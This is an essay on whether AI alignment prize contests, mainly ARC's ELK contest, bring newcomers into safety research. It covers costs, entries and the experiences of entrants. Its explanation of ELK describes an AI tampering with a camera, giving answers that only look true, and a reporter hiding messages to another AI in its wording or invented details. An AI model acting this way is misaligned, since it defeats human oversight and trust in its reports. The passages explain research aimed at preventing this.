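# Do alignment prize contests bring new researchers into AI safety?

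## What alignment prize contests are and how one can lead to a career

In an AI alignment prize contest, an organization or a private donor offers cash for work on an open problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) used a narrower definition in *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, which opened a contest that ran for four rounds. They wanted ideas for giving a future smarter-than-human intelligence goals in line with humanity's, and they excluded work on the dangers of existing machine-learning systems. Later organizers have accepted a wider range of work, and some have asked only about existing systems.

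Prizes normally buy results. Several organizers of alignment contests also hoped to find people, and for some of them that was the main point. The organizers of a pair of essay contests wrote in *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, in late 2022, that people who had never done alignment research were their main target audience. The non-profit ALTER offered $50,000 in 2023 for mathematical work on its research agenda, and the organizer stated in *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* that hiring was the "foremost reason" for doing so. Holden Karnofsky, then on the board of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Berkeley non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, likewise described its 2022 contest as mostly a search for potential hires. (ARC has no connection with the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks.)

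### What an entrant has to do

ARC's contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to report truthfully what it knows. Karnofsky explained the problem in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI operates the vault's defences while people watch through a camera. A robber, or the AI itself, could tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe after it has gone. The trainers want to reward the AI for telling the truth about the diamond, but they can only reward answers that look true to them. An AI that has learned to predict what a human would believe will score as well in training as an honest one, and the two will give different answers only in cases that the humans can't check.

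An entrant proposes a way of training the AI that favors the honest answer. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) then look for a counterexample, an imaginable situation in which the method would still produce the dishonest answer. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, any proposal that survived every counterexample already on the list would earn $5,000, and a promising idea that ARC had not considered could earn up to $50,000. A capable newcomer might therefore hope to win with one good idea, without solving the whole problem. By contrast, the largest scheme that Delaney considers in *AI safety prizes* is a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for "solving alignment". That may work as an incentive, but hardly any newcomers would win it.

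AI Alignment Awards asked for a shorter entry, a 500-word essay on one of two problems. The first was goal misgeneralization, where a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The second was the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable AI that lets people turn it off.

### Prizes, awards, grants and fellowships

In a prize contest, the organizer announces the money before the work exists and pays after judging it, so entrants risk getting nothing. An award for past work cannot have caused that work, though it may encourage more. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports both kinds of award. Alongside the contest prizes, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its published account of a forecasting tournament, which the institute had run in 2022 without specific funding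 from Open Philanthropy.

A grant pays in advance for a plan. Some of the contests ran on grants. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $75,000 over a year and a half for AI Alignment Awards and $49,500 for the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest about language models. A fellowship pays for a person's time. Its organizers choose fellows by application, support them for a fixed period and usually give them a mentor. The organizer of ALTER's prize, by contrast, offered contestants no guidance and considered this an advantage, because the aim was to identify researchers who could manage with very little.

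In practice, it can be hard to tell a prize from an award for past work. ARC opened its contest by paying four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had already made. Mowshowitz and Slepnev accepted only work that first appeared during the contest period, but that rule did not exclude work already under way. When they gave first prize in the second round to a long paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, a commenter on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next* (2018) objected that the paper had been in the works anyway, so the prize had stimulated nothing. Someone, apparently the prize's funder, replied that a test for this would backfire because every winner would have to make it look as though the prize had made a difference. The same worry applies to careers, since a winner who thanks a contest for a new career may be right but is also being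 polite to the people who paid.

### Who counts as a newcomer, and what counts as a safety position

An entrant is anyone who submitted work, whether or not it won. A winner is an entrant who received a full prize, which in the ELK contest meant $5,000 or more. ARC also gave $1,000 honorable mentions to some proposals that didn't win a full prize.

A newcomer is an entrant who, before entering, had never held a paid safety job or a safety fellowship, or published alignment work. A doctoral student in machine learning who has never worked on safety therefore counts, even though such a student already knows how to do research and has much less to learn than, say, a schoolteacher. People with brief experience in the field are harder to classify. CHAI (2019), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, announced Alex Turner's win in the fourth round under the headline "Former CHAI Intern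 Wins AI Alignment Prize". An internship at a safety research center is a short safety job, so he was not a newcomer by this definition. Counting interns as newcomers would make the same contest look more successful at bringing in new people.

A safety position is a job, fellowship or PhD place whose main work is AI safety or alignment. A PhD place in machine learning counts if the thesis is about alignment, but not if the student only writes one alignment paper on the side.

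### The steps from contest to career

A person hears of a contest, studies the problem and submits an entry. The organizers send back feedback or money, and someone with a position to fill notices the work. The entrant applies or is invited, then takes a position and stays in it. At each step, the contest may contribute something, or the entrant might have taken that step anyway. The contest's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

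A contest has the most room to add a researcher when people first hear of it, and a lot depends on who sees the announcement. The organizers of AI Alignment Awards asked readers to forward theirs to student mailing lists and to any smart friend who was good at puzzles. A notice that stays on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of alignment, mostly reaches people who already read about alignment, though some may have started recently. Under the forum's copy of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one recipient of an early award wrote that they had been on the site for about a month and that the money made them want to try harder.

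Seeing who won a contest can motivate people who ignored its announcement. One reader of *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) had paid no attention to the original rules. The list of winners, which included someone this reader had once argued with as an equal, prompted them to put in some actual effort. But this effect may not last. Entries to the AI Alignment Prize fell from over 40 in the first round to 10 in the fourth, and one of the organizers attributed the early numbers to novelty.

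A contest can also train people if they have to learn the subject to enter. Karnofsky expected most people who tried ELK to spend more than half their time just working out the rules. ARC invited questions, however "dumb", and offered to tell anyone who sent a rough outline whether it might qualify. Entrants who learn this way keep what they have learned even if they lose, as most do. In the ELK contest, 141 of 197 proposals earned neither a prize nor an honorable mention. A list of winners would leave out anything those entrants learned.

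Winning a prize is evidence of good work, but the evidence is noisy. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* acknowledges that the judges made many fuzzy calls and that missing a prize was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value. Schukraft similarly said that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners in the Worldviews Contest.

Employers also differ in how much they value a prize. Commenters on the AI Alignment Awards launch complained that its judges had few publications at leading machine-learning conferences. Sam Bowman, who was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, expected the large sums, subjective criteria and insular panel to look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. The organizers answered that they had chosen judges who had thought hard about the contest's two problems, and that established researchers weren't the main audience anyway.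 Such a prize would help a newcomer applying to an alignment non-profit, but it might not help one applying for a PhD in an ordinary machine-learning group.

A $20,000 prize could pay for some months of full-time study, which $1,000 could not. But the money arrives only after the work is done, so it doesn't help someone who can't afford to work on an entry unpaid. In the comments on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (2019), one of the organizers doubted that anybody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000.

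A contest can introduce people who would otherwise never meet, since the judges are often researchers themselves and have to read the entries. ALTER went furthest by promising to consider interested winners for a research post, though without guaranteeing one. Winners of other contests usually had to apply for positions without help. Contests have little influence over whether there is a vacancy, or over the salary and supervision that newcomers need in order to stay. Several commenters on the fourth-round results thought that senior researchers able to mentor were the scarcest resource in the field. If they were right, a contest could find ten able newcomers and most of them would still not find a place to work.

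Two cases from the AI Alignment Prize show how easy it is to misread a contest's success. A winner of the third round recalled that he developed the winning idea for an internship application to CHAI, then extended it as a final project for a statistics course, working perhaps five to ten hours a week. He seems to have been entering the field anyway, although the recognition may have helped him keep going. Scott Garrabrant, who won the first round, said that his winning post had sat in a drafts folder for months, about a fifth written, and that he probably would not have finished it without the prize. He also credited the prize with getting him to start writing publicly. The prize increased his output but did not bring him into the field, because he already worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research organization.

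### The main contests

| Contest | Year | Organizer | Entries | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize (four rounds) | 2017–18 | Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev | about 99 | $60,000 |
| ELK contest | 2022 | Alignment Research Center | 197 | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 2022 | FAR AI | 99 | about $55,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 2022–23 | AI Alignment Awards | 118 | about $66,000 |
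| AI Worldviews Contest | 2023 | Open Philanthropy | 135 | $225,000 |
| SafeBench | 2024–25 | Center for AI Safety | nearly 100 | $250,000 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. Sempere's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives a total of $50,000 for the first contest, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000. For the Inverse Scaling Prize, which rewarded examples of tasks that language models do worse at as they get larger, *Inverse Scaling* (2023) counts 99 submissions, while the organizers reported "over 80 unique submissions" in *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*. They offered up to $250,000 but awarded only 11 prizes, all in the lowest tier, which would total $55,000 at the advertised $5,000 each. The total for AI Alignment Awards combines seven final prizes with five honorable mentions of $1,000 each. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* states those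 counts but lists six recipients of honorable mentions.

SafeBench offered prizes for benchmarks, which are standard tests, that measure the safety of AI systems. Its organizers gave entrants eleven months, according to *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement*, and Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported eight winning submissions. Smaller contests continue. AI4D's *Africa AI Safety Prize Competition* advertised $10,000 for safety tools suited to African communities, with a deadline in May 2026.

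The number of entries can also overstate the number of people who entered. In the first part of the ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people. The prize money doesn't account for the time organizers and judges spend, which Sempere names as one of the two bottlenecks of the AI Alignment Prize, along with a lack of prestige.

Judging any of these contests as a way to recruit researchers means answering three questions. The first is how many of its winners were new to AI safety when they entered. The second is whether the contest changed their path, which requires comparing what they did with a guess at what they would have done without it. If the contest did bring some people in, the third is whether a fellowship, a hackathon or a job advertisement could have brought in as many for less money.

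## The case that contests find researchers whom ordinary hiring misses

An ordinary hiring round can only consider people who apply. Someone who could do alignment research but assumes it takes a PhD or years of reading won't apply. Holden Karnofsky thought this was happening to ARC. In a post urging people to try the ELK contest, he wrote that the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires for ARC". He also passed on ARC's worry that good candidates were "selecting themselves out" because they overestimated how much experience the work required.

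Karnofsky argued that in a field this young, much of what a good hire needs is the ability to keep asking naive questions until they understand. He thought a general technical background was probably very important too, but that a background in alignment was not. If he was right, a CV is a poor guide, since it gives little idea of how someone behaves when they're confused. A contest entry is better evidence because it shows what a stranger managed to do with a real problem.

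The Alignment Research Center described the contest more modestly and did not mention hiring in its announcement. It said a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. It also wanted them to understand its research methods, and it was willing to pay for some ideas it had already considered.

The two descriptions imply different standards of success. ARC had two researchers and hoped to hire one or two more in early 2022, so on Karnofsky's account a single good hire would have largely justified the contest. On ARC's account, entrants who learned a lot and then worked elsewhere would also count, as would entrants who lost. Both accounts could be true. Karnofsky sat on ARC's board and admitted to being "a bit desperate" for it to hire well, so he had reason to put recruitment first. ARC may also have seen that people who doubted themselves would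 be less likely to enter a contest that looked like a job test.

ARC's job notice from the same months fits Karnofsky's description. ARC especially encouraged readers to apply if they were excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples like those in its ELK report. It listed having ideas for ELK, even ones that didn't work, as one sign of a good fit.

But the same notice weakens his argument a little. ARC said it was open to people with no research background and encouraged them to err on the side of applying. The contest therefore had no formal barrier to remove, and could only help find newcomers who didn't believe the notice or couldn't tell whether it applied to them.

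A machine-learning engineer with about seven years' experience commented under Karnofsky's post that, after two hours of reading, they had come up with two strategies and no counterexample to either. The engineer suspected they had misunderstood something and didn't want to waste ARC's time by submitting the strategies. Two people replied that ARC would want to see them, and one added that a short email with a few bullet points would be enough. An ARC researcher then confirmed this. This is only one anecdote, but it matches the hesitation Karnofsky described, and it's hard to imagine a similar exchange about a job application.

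### The contest as a work sample

Employers use work samples, which are tasks that resemble the job, to judge whether a candidate would do the job well. The task in the ELK contest was very close to the work ARC's researchers were doing at the time. Entrants started from the report behind the contest, which ARC had recommended as the clearest way to understand its problems and methods.

In the diamond example, one part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a sequence of actions. A second part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers people's questions. The training method has to produce an honest reporter, which translates the information in that state into answers, rather than one that works out what a person watching the video would believe.

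The entrant is the "builder" in this game, and ARC, which looks for the counterexample, is the "breaker". One family of proposals began with two situations that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. An honest reporter answers differently in the two situations and a dishonest one doesn't, so the builder suggests rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The breaker replies that a dishonest reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. Its answers would then vary without being more truthful. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind earned only an honorable mention.

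Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when a second AI could make good use of its answers. The obvious problem is that the reporter could hide messages to the second AI in its choice of words. Some entrants anticipated this, and either removed the wording or required the answers to be consistent with each other. To break these versions, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide its messages in invented details about things the camera doesn't show. ARC considered that a substantial new assumption, so it awarded these entrants prizes. Among these proposals, whether an entrant received $1,000 or at least $5,000 depended largely on whether they had dealt with the obvious attack on their own idea.

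That skill was central to ARC's research. Karnofsky described ARC's researchers as treating an idea as a failure if they can think of any way for it to fail, which lets them try and reject many ideas quickly. Each contest entry was one round of the same process. A proposal had to survive every listed counterexample, so entrants also had to understand why earlier ideas had failed. ARC asked them to be precise enough that its staff could see how to implement the proposal, unless they supplied a new counterexample. Entrants could also earn money as breakers, because ARC offered intermediate prizes for proposals that came with new counterexamples.

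A big attraction for Karnofsky was that entrants had to make a single move in a game and could learn from several examples of earlier moves. He thought people find it much easier to attempt something when they have seen a few successes.

He also thought the invitation to ask naive questions was very important. While reviewing a draft of the report, he had asked why some very basic steps wouldn't solve the problem. The writers had assumed that readers would see why, and they changed the text. Members of the public asked similar questions in the comments on ARC's announcement. One self-described newcomer suggested putting a chip in the diamond that would keep sending signed messages to prove it was there. That is a sensible way to protect a diamond, but ARC was mainly interested in cases where people can't prevent tampering with the sensors. An open invitation will attract many suggestions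 like this, and someone has to explain to each person what they have missed.

### How long a proposal took

In a comment on Karnofsky's post, an ARC researcher said they would consider someone who had never really engaged with alignment a "pretty good fit" for alignment research if that person came up with a decent proposal after about 10 hours with the report, 10 hours resolving their confusions and 10 hours trying to devise something. This assumed a fairly technical background, such as a degree in mathematics or computer science. People who had already thought a lot about alignment would need to do it in two to eight hours to make the same impression, and the researcher expected many existing alignment researchers to take less than an hour.

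Other commenters gave figures for themselves:

| Person | Background | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | Computer science degree; co-wrote the ELK report | about 20 (her estimate, starting from the finished report) | an even chance of $5,000 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Almost no formal technical education; years of conversations about AI | 20–30 | proposals worth $15,000, though he was ineligible |
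| A commenter with a long background in machine learning and alignment | Already able to follow the report easily | about 6 | a proposal and a counterexample to it |
| A software engineer | 15 years' experience, almost none in machine learning | 8, with about 20 planned | no proposal yet |

None of the people in the table who had a proposal, or expected to produce one, was a newcomer. Cotra had spent about 100 hours on the report as a co-author and often talked to Christiano. Her figure of 20 hours is a guess at how she would have done without that work but with those conversations.

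Karnofsky's CV would not have impressed an employer looking for theorists, but ARC's judges awarded his proposals $15,000. We would expect cases like this if contests find researchers whom ordinary hiring misses. But he had discussed AI safety with Christiano for years and had questioned the authors while they were writing the report, so a stranger with the same education would have found it much harder to win a prize.

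The ARC researcher cautioned that while producing a proposal in the stated time suggests that someone might be a good researcher, failing to produce one doesn't suggest that they wouldn't be. Karnofsky, for example, reported after 10 to 15 hours that he wasn't clearly on track for a prize. He got there after roughly as long again, but if he had been busier that month, he would have looked like a failure.

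An employer can reasonably use a contest to add candidates to a list, but not to rule anyone out. This was probably fine for ARC, which had only one or two places to fill and didn't need to find every able candidate. A contest is less satisfactory for anyone hoping to find most of the hidden talent in a population, and nobody knows how many able people tried ELK and produced nothing.

The benchmark was also a judgment rather than a finding. ARC was about a year old and had two researchers, so it couldn't have checked the 30-hour figure against the careers of people it had hired. Readers also can't tell from a finished proposal how long it took. A clever newcomer may need thirty hours to write what an experienced person writes in one, and the benchmark treats those two results very differently.

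### What people gained without a prize

A manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a non-profit that supports the effective altruism community, took a week off work to try the problem, having done some machine learning but no technical safety research. The resulting proposal got past the report's counterexamples to one class of methods but failed against a very similar counterexample. The manager had expected only about a one in three chance of getting that far.

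The manager thought the first three days were a good use of time but wasn't sure about the last one or two. Most of the learning about what it's like to be a junior safety researcher had happened by then. Spending three days to find that out is a smaller commitment than leaving a job or starting a degree. The manager called the contest a great opportunity for people to get involved in alignment research, and was sad that so few people were able to run one.

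Others described smaller gains. The software engineer in the table was encouraged to find the first part of the report easy to follow, and thought refreshing some knowledge of machine learning was worthwhile even without a new idea. Another person, commenting after ARC announced its first set of prizes, had spent a lot of time on what seemed to be dead ends. They weren't sure what this implied about their fitness for the field, but they had picked up a few basics of modern machine learning.

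For people in Berkeley, the contest was also a social event. One entrant, who had recently moved there to learn about AI safety, remembered weekend retreats about ELK and people trading proposals over lunch and dinner. Many junior researchers first tested whether theoretical work suited them by trying the problem. The entrant said this shared culture led to more time thinking about alignment and to new collaborators, but had some sympathy for the worry that it made people's thinking less independent. Someone working alone in another city could read the same report and compete for the same prizes, but had much less contact with other entrants.

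The least happy account came from someone ARC might have been especially glad to find, an entrant with no experience in AI safety who knew how to exploit unexpected behavior in complex technical systems. They entered partly to see whether a career change made sense. ARC sent short comments on their experience of working on the problem but none on their approach, and didn't answer a follow-up message. The entrant then asked publicly whether the work was so far off that it didn't deserve a reply, and said the answer might affect their interest in contributing to AI safety.

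Readers reassured the entrant. One compared them to job applicants who pass several interviews, are rejected at the end and decide that they must be terrible candidates. The entrant accepted that silence was at most a weak signal and said they were still happy to have tried.

ARC had warned that it might run out of time to respond if many people entered. Most of the proposals arrived after mid-January, so the warning was fair. But the argument for contests depends on reaching people who underrate themselves, and they are likely to take silence badly, perhaps as confirmation of their doubts. A winner of the earlier AI Alignment Prize suspected that it had also discouraged some early entrants, who gave up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could hope to produce. He had felt this himself in the second round.

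These accounts aren't representative, because people who enjoyed the problem were more likely to write about it than people who closed the report after an hour. Karnofsky's post made one reader feel able to contribute to alignment for the first time, but the reader then found the counterexamples overwhelming, couldn't tell whether to give up or try harder, and wished somebody would run a two-hour class. Most of the gains people reported were in understanding, as ARC had promised, but that falls short of becoming a researcher.

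### Who can spare thirty hours

The ARC researcher's benchmark adds up to most of a working week, and only winners get paid for it. Cotra calculated that an even chance of $5,000 after 20 hours came to about $125 an hour, or more counting the larger prizes. The typical entrant could expect much less. ARC paid out $274,000 for 197 proposals, or about $1,400 each. If a proposal took 30 hours, that is roughly $46 an hour on average, and most entrants received nothing.

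Some people can treat contest work as a hobby. Karnofsky said a good amount of his time felt like leisure and he could do much of the thinking on walks. The manager could take a week off. Another reader had other commitments and wanted to spread the work over a few weeks, but was afraid the contest would end before they finished because ARC had first said it might close early. ARC eventually accepted entries until mid-February, which must have helped, but people still had to plan around the original January notice.

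The rules also made it harder to enter late. When several people submitted a similar idea, the Alignment Research Center could post it with a counterexample, which every later proposal also had to address. This was reasonable if the aim was to make progress on ELK, but it was a bit perverse as a test of newcomers, because people who needed a month to learn the subject faced a longer list of counterexamples than those who already knew it.

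Applicants for a job at ARC filled in a short form, and the process at the time then included a two-hour remote interview, a day on site and, where possible, a longer trial. An applicant might spend about 10 hours before any trial, nearly all of it after ARC had shown some interest. A contest, by contrast, requires everyone to do the most work at the start. If all 197 proposals took 30 hours each, entrants spent about 5,900 hours in total, or around three years of full-time work. Some of them learned a lot, so the time wasn't wasted, but it was a lot of candidates' time to use to fill one or two posts.

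The earlier AI Alignment Prize had the same difficulty. Someone who worked on the LessWrong website said he hadn't entered because he expected to need about a month to produce anything that could win. One of the prize's organizers concluded from that discussion that beginners need gradual rewards rather than a single high-stakes prize, and that a flat subsidy for study and mentoring might work better. ELK came closer to this by offering $1,000 honorable mentions and replying to rough outlines, but it didn't pay anyone to learn.

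Ordinary hiring overlooks people who lack credentials or confidence, and a contest like ELK can find some of them. But such contests seem to miss people who don't have a free week, or who aren't willing to spend it on an entry that may win nothing.

### Whether a quick proposal predicts years of research

A good work sample has to resemble the job. In early 2022, the contest task closely resembled the work of ARC's researchers, who spent their time proposing algorithms and breaking them. But an entrant only had to do this once, on a problem someone else had chosen and explained at length, with a list of past mistakes to learn from.

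The job requires more than that. In a later hiring notice, ARC described its theory researchers as working independently most of the time, checking in perhaps twice a week, and breaking large problems into smaller ones. It compared the work to academic research in pure mathematics or theoretical computer science. The team also spent a significant part of its time deciding what to work on. Thirty hours of work on ELK would reveal little about how someone copes after four months without solving a problem, or whether they can tell that it's the wrong problem to work on.

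The contest was also a better test of competence than of originality. When ARC published the results, it said that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much the proposals would resemble each other. This overlap is useful in a work sample, because judges can mark an answer more reliably when they already know the approach. A newcomer who retraces in a few weeks some of what two specialists had worked out over several months is clearly able. It is harder to say whether that person would go on to have an idea that the specialists hadn't had. Karnofsky, whose proposals would have won $15,000, wrote that he hadn't come up with anything he would be excited about as real progress on alignment.

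The abilities a job requires can also change. When ARC published *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, it needed people with a strong theoretical background, for example in mathematics or physics, more than it had in its previous hiring round, though it was still open to applicants without a research record. A clever proposal about reporters and hidden cameras required no proofs, so it would presumably have been weaker evidence for this job than for the one in 2022. An employer hiring for a career has to guess which abilities will matter in five years, and a contest about this year's problem is a narrow basis for that guess.

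ARC didn't try to hire people on their proposals alone. It held interviews and site visits in the same period and preferred to add a longer trial, which comes much closer to testing sustained research. The contest could therefore be useful just by getting someone to an interview. That may be the hardest step for a person with no publications or contacts in the field, and the argument for contests is most convincing for such people.

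Ideally one would compare the later research of people who did well in the contest with that of people hired in the usual way. ARC's staff alone are too few for that comparison, because its theory team had only three permanent members at the time of the later notice, and two of them had been there before the contest began.

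## The case that contests mostly reward people already on their way in

People who have already decided to work on AI safety have advantages in an alignment contest. They read the forums where organizers announce contests, they know the vocabulary, and they may have a salary or grant that lets them spend weeks on an entry. Sceptics expect them to win most of the prizes. If so, a contest mainly gives money and a line on a CV to people who would have looked for a safety job anyway.

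Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities, a research organization, made a version of this argument about a much larger prize than ARC's. A colleague quoted her in an autumn 2022 evaluation of a highly advertised alignment contest worth tens of millions of dollars or more. She thought a large share of the entrants would have to be new to alignment research, because otherwise the prize would just redirect existing work toward certain problems. She also doubted that money would attract the right people. Those with established careers in computer science probably earn well and would give up a lot by switching, so the people who most wanted the cash might not be the best researchers.

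The evaluation's author, a self-described junior generalist, spent about 16 hours on it and ended up "mildly excited" about such a prize, but only if somebody ran it especially well. The evaluation's numbers are guesses, though many of its arguments apply to smaller contests too.

Buhl's doubt about money is most convincing for people in mid-career. A student has no salary to give up, and $5,000 is a lot to most students. Whether students enter probably depends less on the money than on whether they hear about the contest and can understand the question.

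### Who hears about a contest and can follow it

ARC took questions about its contest on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and Karnofsky promoted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker, offered $500,000 for analysis that would change its forecasts about AI and asked entrants to publish on one of those three sites. It also accepted work published elsewhere if the entrant filled in a form, so outsiders could enter if they found out about the contest.

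Entrants also had to understand the question. Karnofsky warned in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that nobody had tested ARC's "extremely dense" report for clarity, and that many people would lack the background to follow it at all. One commenter on ARC's announcement, who knew little about machine learning and hadn't read the whole report, quoted the sentence saying that all ARC's counterexamples were based on a mismatch between two Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities) and said they were confused. Another commenter had discussed the diamond example with a group, and the robber had confused them. They thought the real worry was an AI fooling people, so they didn't see why the example needed an outside thief.

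Another forum user referred the reader who wished for a two-hour class on ELK to a Slack group for alignment, a Discord server and a Facebook group where it might be possible to hire a tutor. This meant that a newcomer had to join more of the community's online groups just to learn how to enter the contest.

One team tried to design a contest without this problem. *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas* asked for a question that smart high-school students could understand from a few sentences or pictures and answer in a few hours, with no background in machine learning. The team liked ELK's visuals and thought it was approachable, but noted that it was long, that proposals usually took a long time to develop, and that it focused on ARC's own approach to alignment. The one proposal in the comments asked entrants to find the flaws in two technical schemes for aligning AI, with links to further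 reading. The commenter rightly thought that engaging with earlier research was an important part of doing research, but the proposal shows how hard it is to write a question that tests research ability and that a complete outsider can answer.

Defenders of contests can reply that a large enough prize would be news outside the forums. In a comment on Wildeford's *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk* (2022), Julian Hazell argued that an alignment prize could plausibly attract computer scientists who would otherwise be doing something else. The most ambitious recent version of this argument is *Pulling on AI safety with money* (2026), which proposes committing billions of dollars to specific safety goals. Its author expects the money to attract founders and investors, as it has in building more capable AI.

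But the author also concedes that the winners will care about whatever the prize specifies, and "After they get their cash, they might be gone." This is a serious flaw if the aim is to recruit researchers, though a tolerable one if the aim is to buy a result. More encouragingly, Delaney credits the autonomous-vehicle challenges run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, with bringing diverse talent into that field. But it's easier to tell whether a car has driven itself around a course than whether someone has made progress on alignment, and Delaney is pessimistic about writing detailed technical criteria for an alignment prize.

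It's also unclear whether larger prizes would bring in many more people. The Rethink Priorities author would be surprised by a major difference in submissions between a $100 million prize and a $1 billion one, and suggested recruiting prominent mathematicians as sponsors. Oliver Zhang told the author that participation in some earlier Center for AI Safety prizes had depended heavily on whether the topic was within mainstream research. Austin, a commenter on Delaney's post, wrote in August 2026 that people who like prizes overrate large sums of money and should put more effort into chasing potential entrants, making it easy to take part and giving fast feedback. This seems a better answer to the first objection than a larger prize, but it requires more staff time.

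### Working before the money arrives

Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) says one advantage of prizes is that funders "only pay for the final success". Wildeford, who worked at Rethink Priorities but was writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that entrants aren't risk-neutral about their own finances and shouldn't be, and that they often lack the money to start. One commenter, Amber Dawn, had considered entering several contests but never did, partly because of the financial risk.

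Entering a contest is much easier when someone is already paying for the work. In *Personal review of participation in the Open Philanthropy*, an entrant in an Open Philanthropy contest estimated that skipping it would have saved two authors about 44 hours. They still thought the time was justified because the project was already part of their job, they could reuse much of the writing, and they had needed a deadline. An outsider with an equally good idea would have had to do that work in their spare time.

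A similar complaint appears in the comments on *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*. One reader had stopped following the prize because the winners seemed to be mostly people who "would have done their work anyway". Another replied that this was to be expected at first. If only a few people can do excellent research, this reader argued, established researchers will win early, and promising newcomers will work to catch up only once they believe the prizes will continue. The second reader thought this could take more than a year and wanted organizers to commit in advance to keep paying. This is a reasonable defence of a long-running prize, but neither contest lasted long enough to test it properly. The ELK contest lasted about six weeks, and the AI Alignment Prize ended after about a year.

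The Rethink Priorities author suggested that very large salaries might be better than a prize. A salary buys nearly full-time work, while a prize may buy ten hours of optional attention that may not lead to more. In the author's middle scenario, a $1 billion prize would attract about 175,000 hours of research, at around $5,700 an hour. A $100 million prize that attracted the same effort would cost about $570 an hour.

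These figures depend on several guesses. The author took an estimate that one Millennium Prize problem in mathematics had attracted a million hours of work, multiplied it by seven to cover the full set, and assumed that an alignment prize would do one-fortieth as well. ELK's cost of roughly $46 an hour looks much lower, but only because most entrants worked for nothing, which is what the sceptics object to.

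Newcomers also need colleagues, and Delaney argues that prizes discourage collaboration. Competitors have a reason to withhold the early results and failed ideas that beginners could learn from. The ELK contest may have been an exception, at least in Berkeley, where people traded proposals over lunch.

Organizers can fix some of this. Wildeford suggests giving promising teams money to get started and paying smaller prizes at milestones. Delaney recommends combining prizes with upfront funding. *Pulling on AI safety with money* proposes that investors pay contestants' costs in exchange for equity, which might work for a company pursuing a billion-dollar prize but not for a student with a proposal worth $5,000. The more an organizer pays people before they have produced anything, the more the contest resembles a grant program, which also has to choose among applicants in advance.

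Oblinger defends prizes differently. He suspects that for every researcher with full-time funding for AI safety, ten qualified people have ideas but will probably never get such funding. Prizes let them contribute at low cost. He may well be right, but this doesn't help the recruitment argument much, since by his own account these people will probably never hold full-time safety jobs. He also thought their work would take longer and ideally involve a lot of feedback from full-time researchers.

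The best reply to the complaint that contests offer no mentoring is probably that they can give feedback. The Alignment Research Center planned to answer rough outlines with short verdicts, including one to tell entrants which issue still needed work. A beginner who gets such an answer within days can avoid weeks of wasted effort, as they could with a good mentor. But a mentor also does things a short verdict can't, such as helping people choose problems, noticing their bad habits over several months, and writing them a reference.

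### What losing tells people

Some people stay away because they're afraid of doing badly in public. Kirsten, another commenter on Wildeford's notes, thought she could lose more in reputation and self-esteem by publishing something really poor than she could gain from a prize. She had entered one contest where other people couldn't see her work, but couldn't remember entering any where they could. Someone replied that people with less of a reputation might see status as the main reward. Newcomers could react either way. ARC took entries privately and didn't publish them all, so its contest was less intimidating than one that requires a public post.

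People who do enter and lose may conclude that they have no talent for the work. In the ELK contest, that would often have been a mistake. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that missing a prize "isn't a consistent signal", that it used slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and that it made "plenty of mistakes" it didn't have time to correct.

Some entrants proposed penalizing the reporter for using too much of the predictor's internal state, and judging these proposals could require fine distinctions. One version failed against a counterexample that had the same structure as one in ARC's report but wasn't technically the same. ARC found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether this version deserved a prize. Most of the proposals had other features that required a more complex counterexample, so ARC rarely had to decide. Still, an entrant with a simpler proposal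 could have won or missed out on $5,000 depending on ARC's decision.

Wildeford thought organizers often believe they have explained what they want when they haven't, which leads to wasted work and disappointment. Mark Xu, one of ARC's two researchers at the time of the contest, told the Rethink Priorities author that entrants should know what a winning proposal requires, and that "these five alignment researchers think your proposal will work" is a poor standard. *Pulling on AI safety with money* describes a contest run by XPRIZE, which organizes large technology prizes. The organizers added rules partway through and many competitors dropped out. Several others met the objective criteria but failed a subjective assessment, and nobody received the grand prize.

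ARC gave losing entrants more feedback. It published its counterexamples in advance, and its results post explained what was wrong with the main families of proposals, which made up about 90% of submissions. Most losing entrants could look up why their idea had failed, which most rejected job applicants can't do. But they couldn't have learned from the explanation whether to try again.

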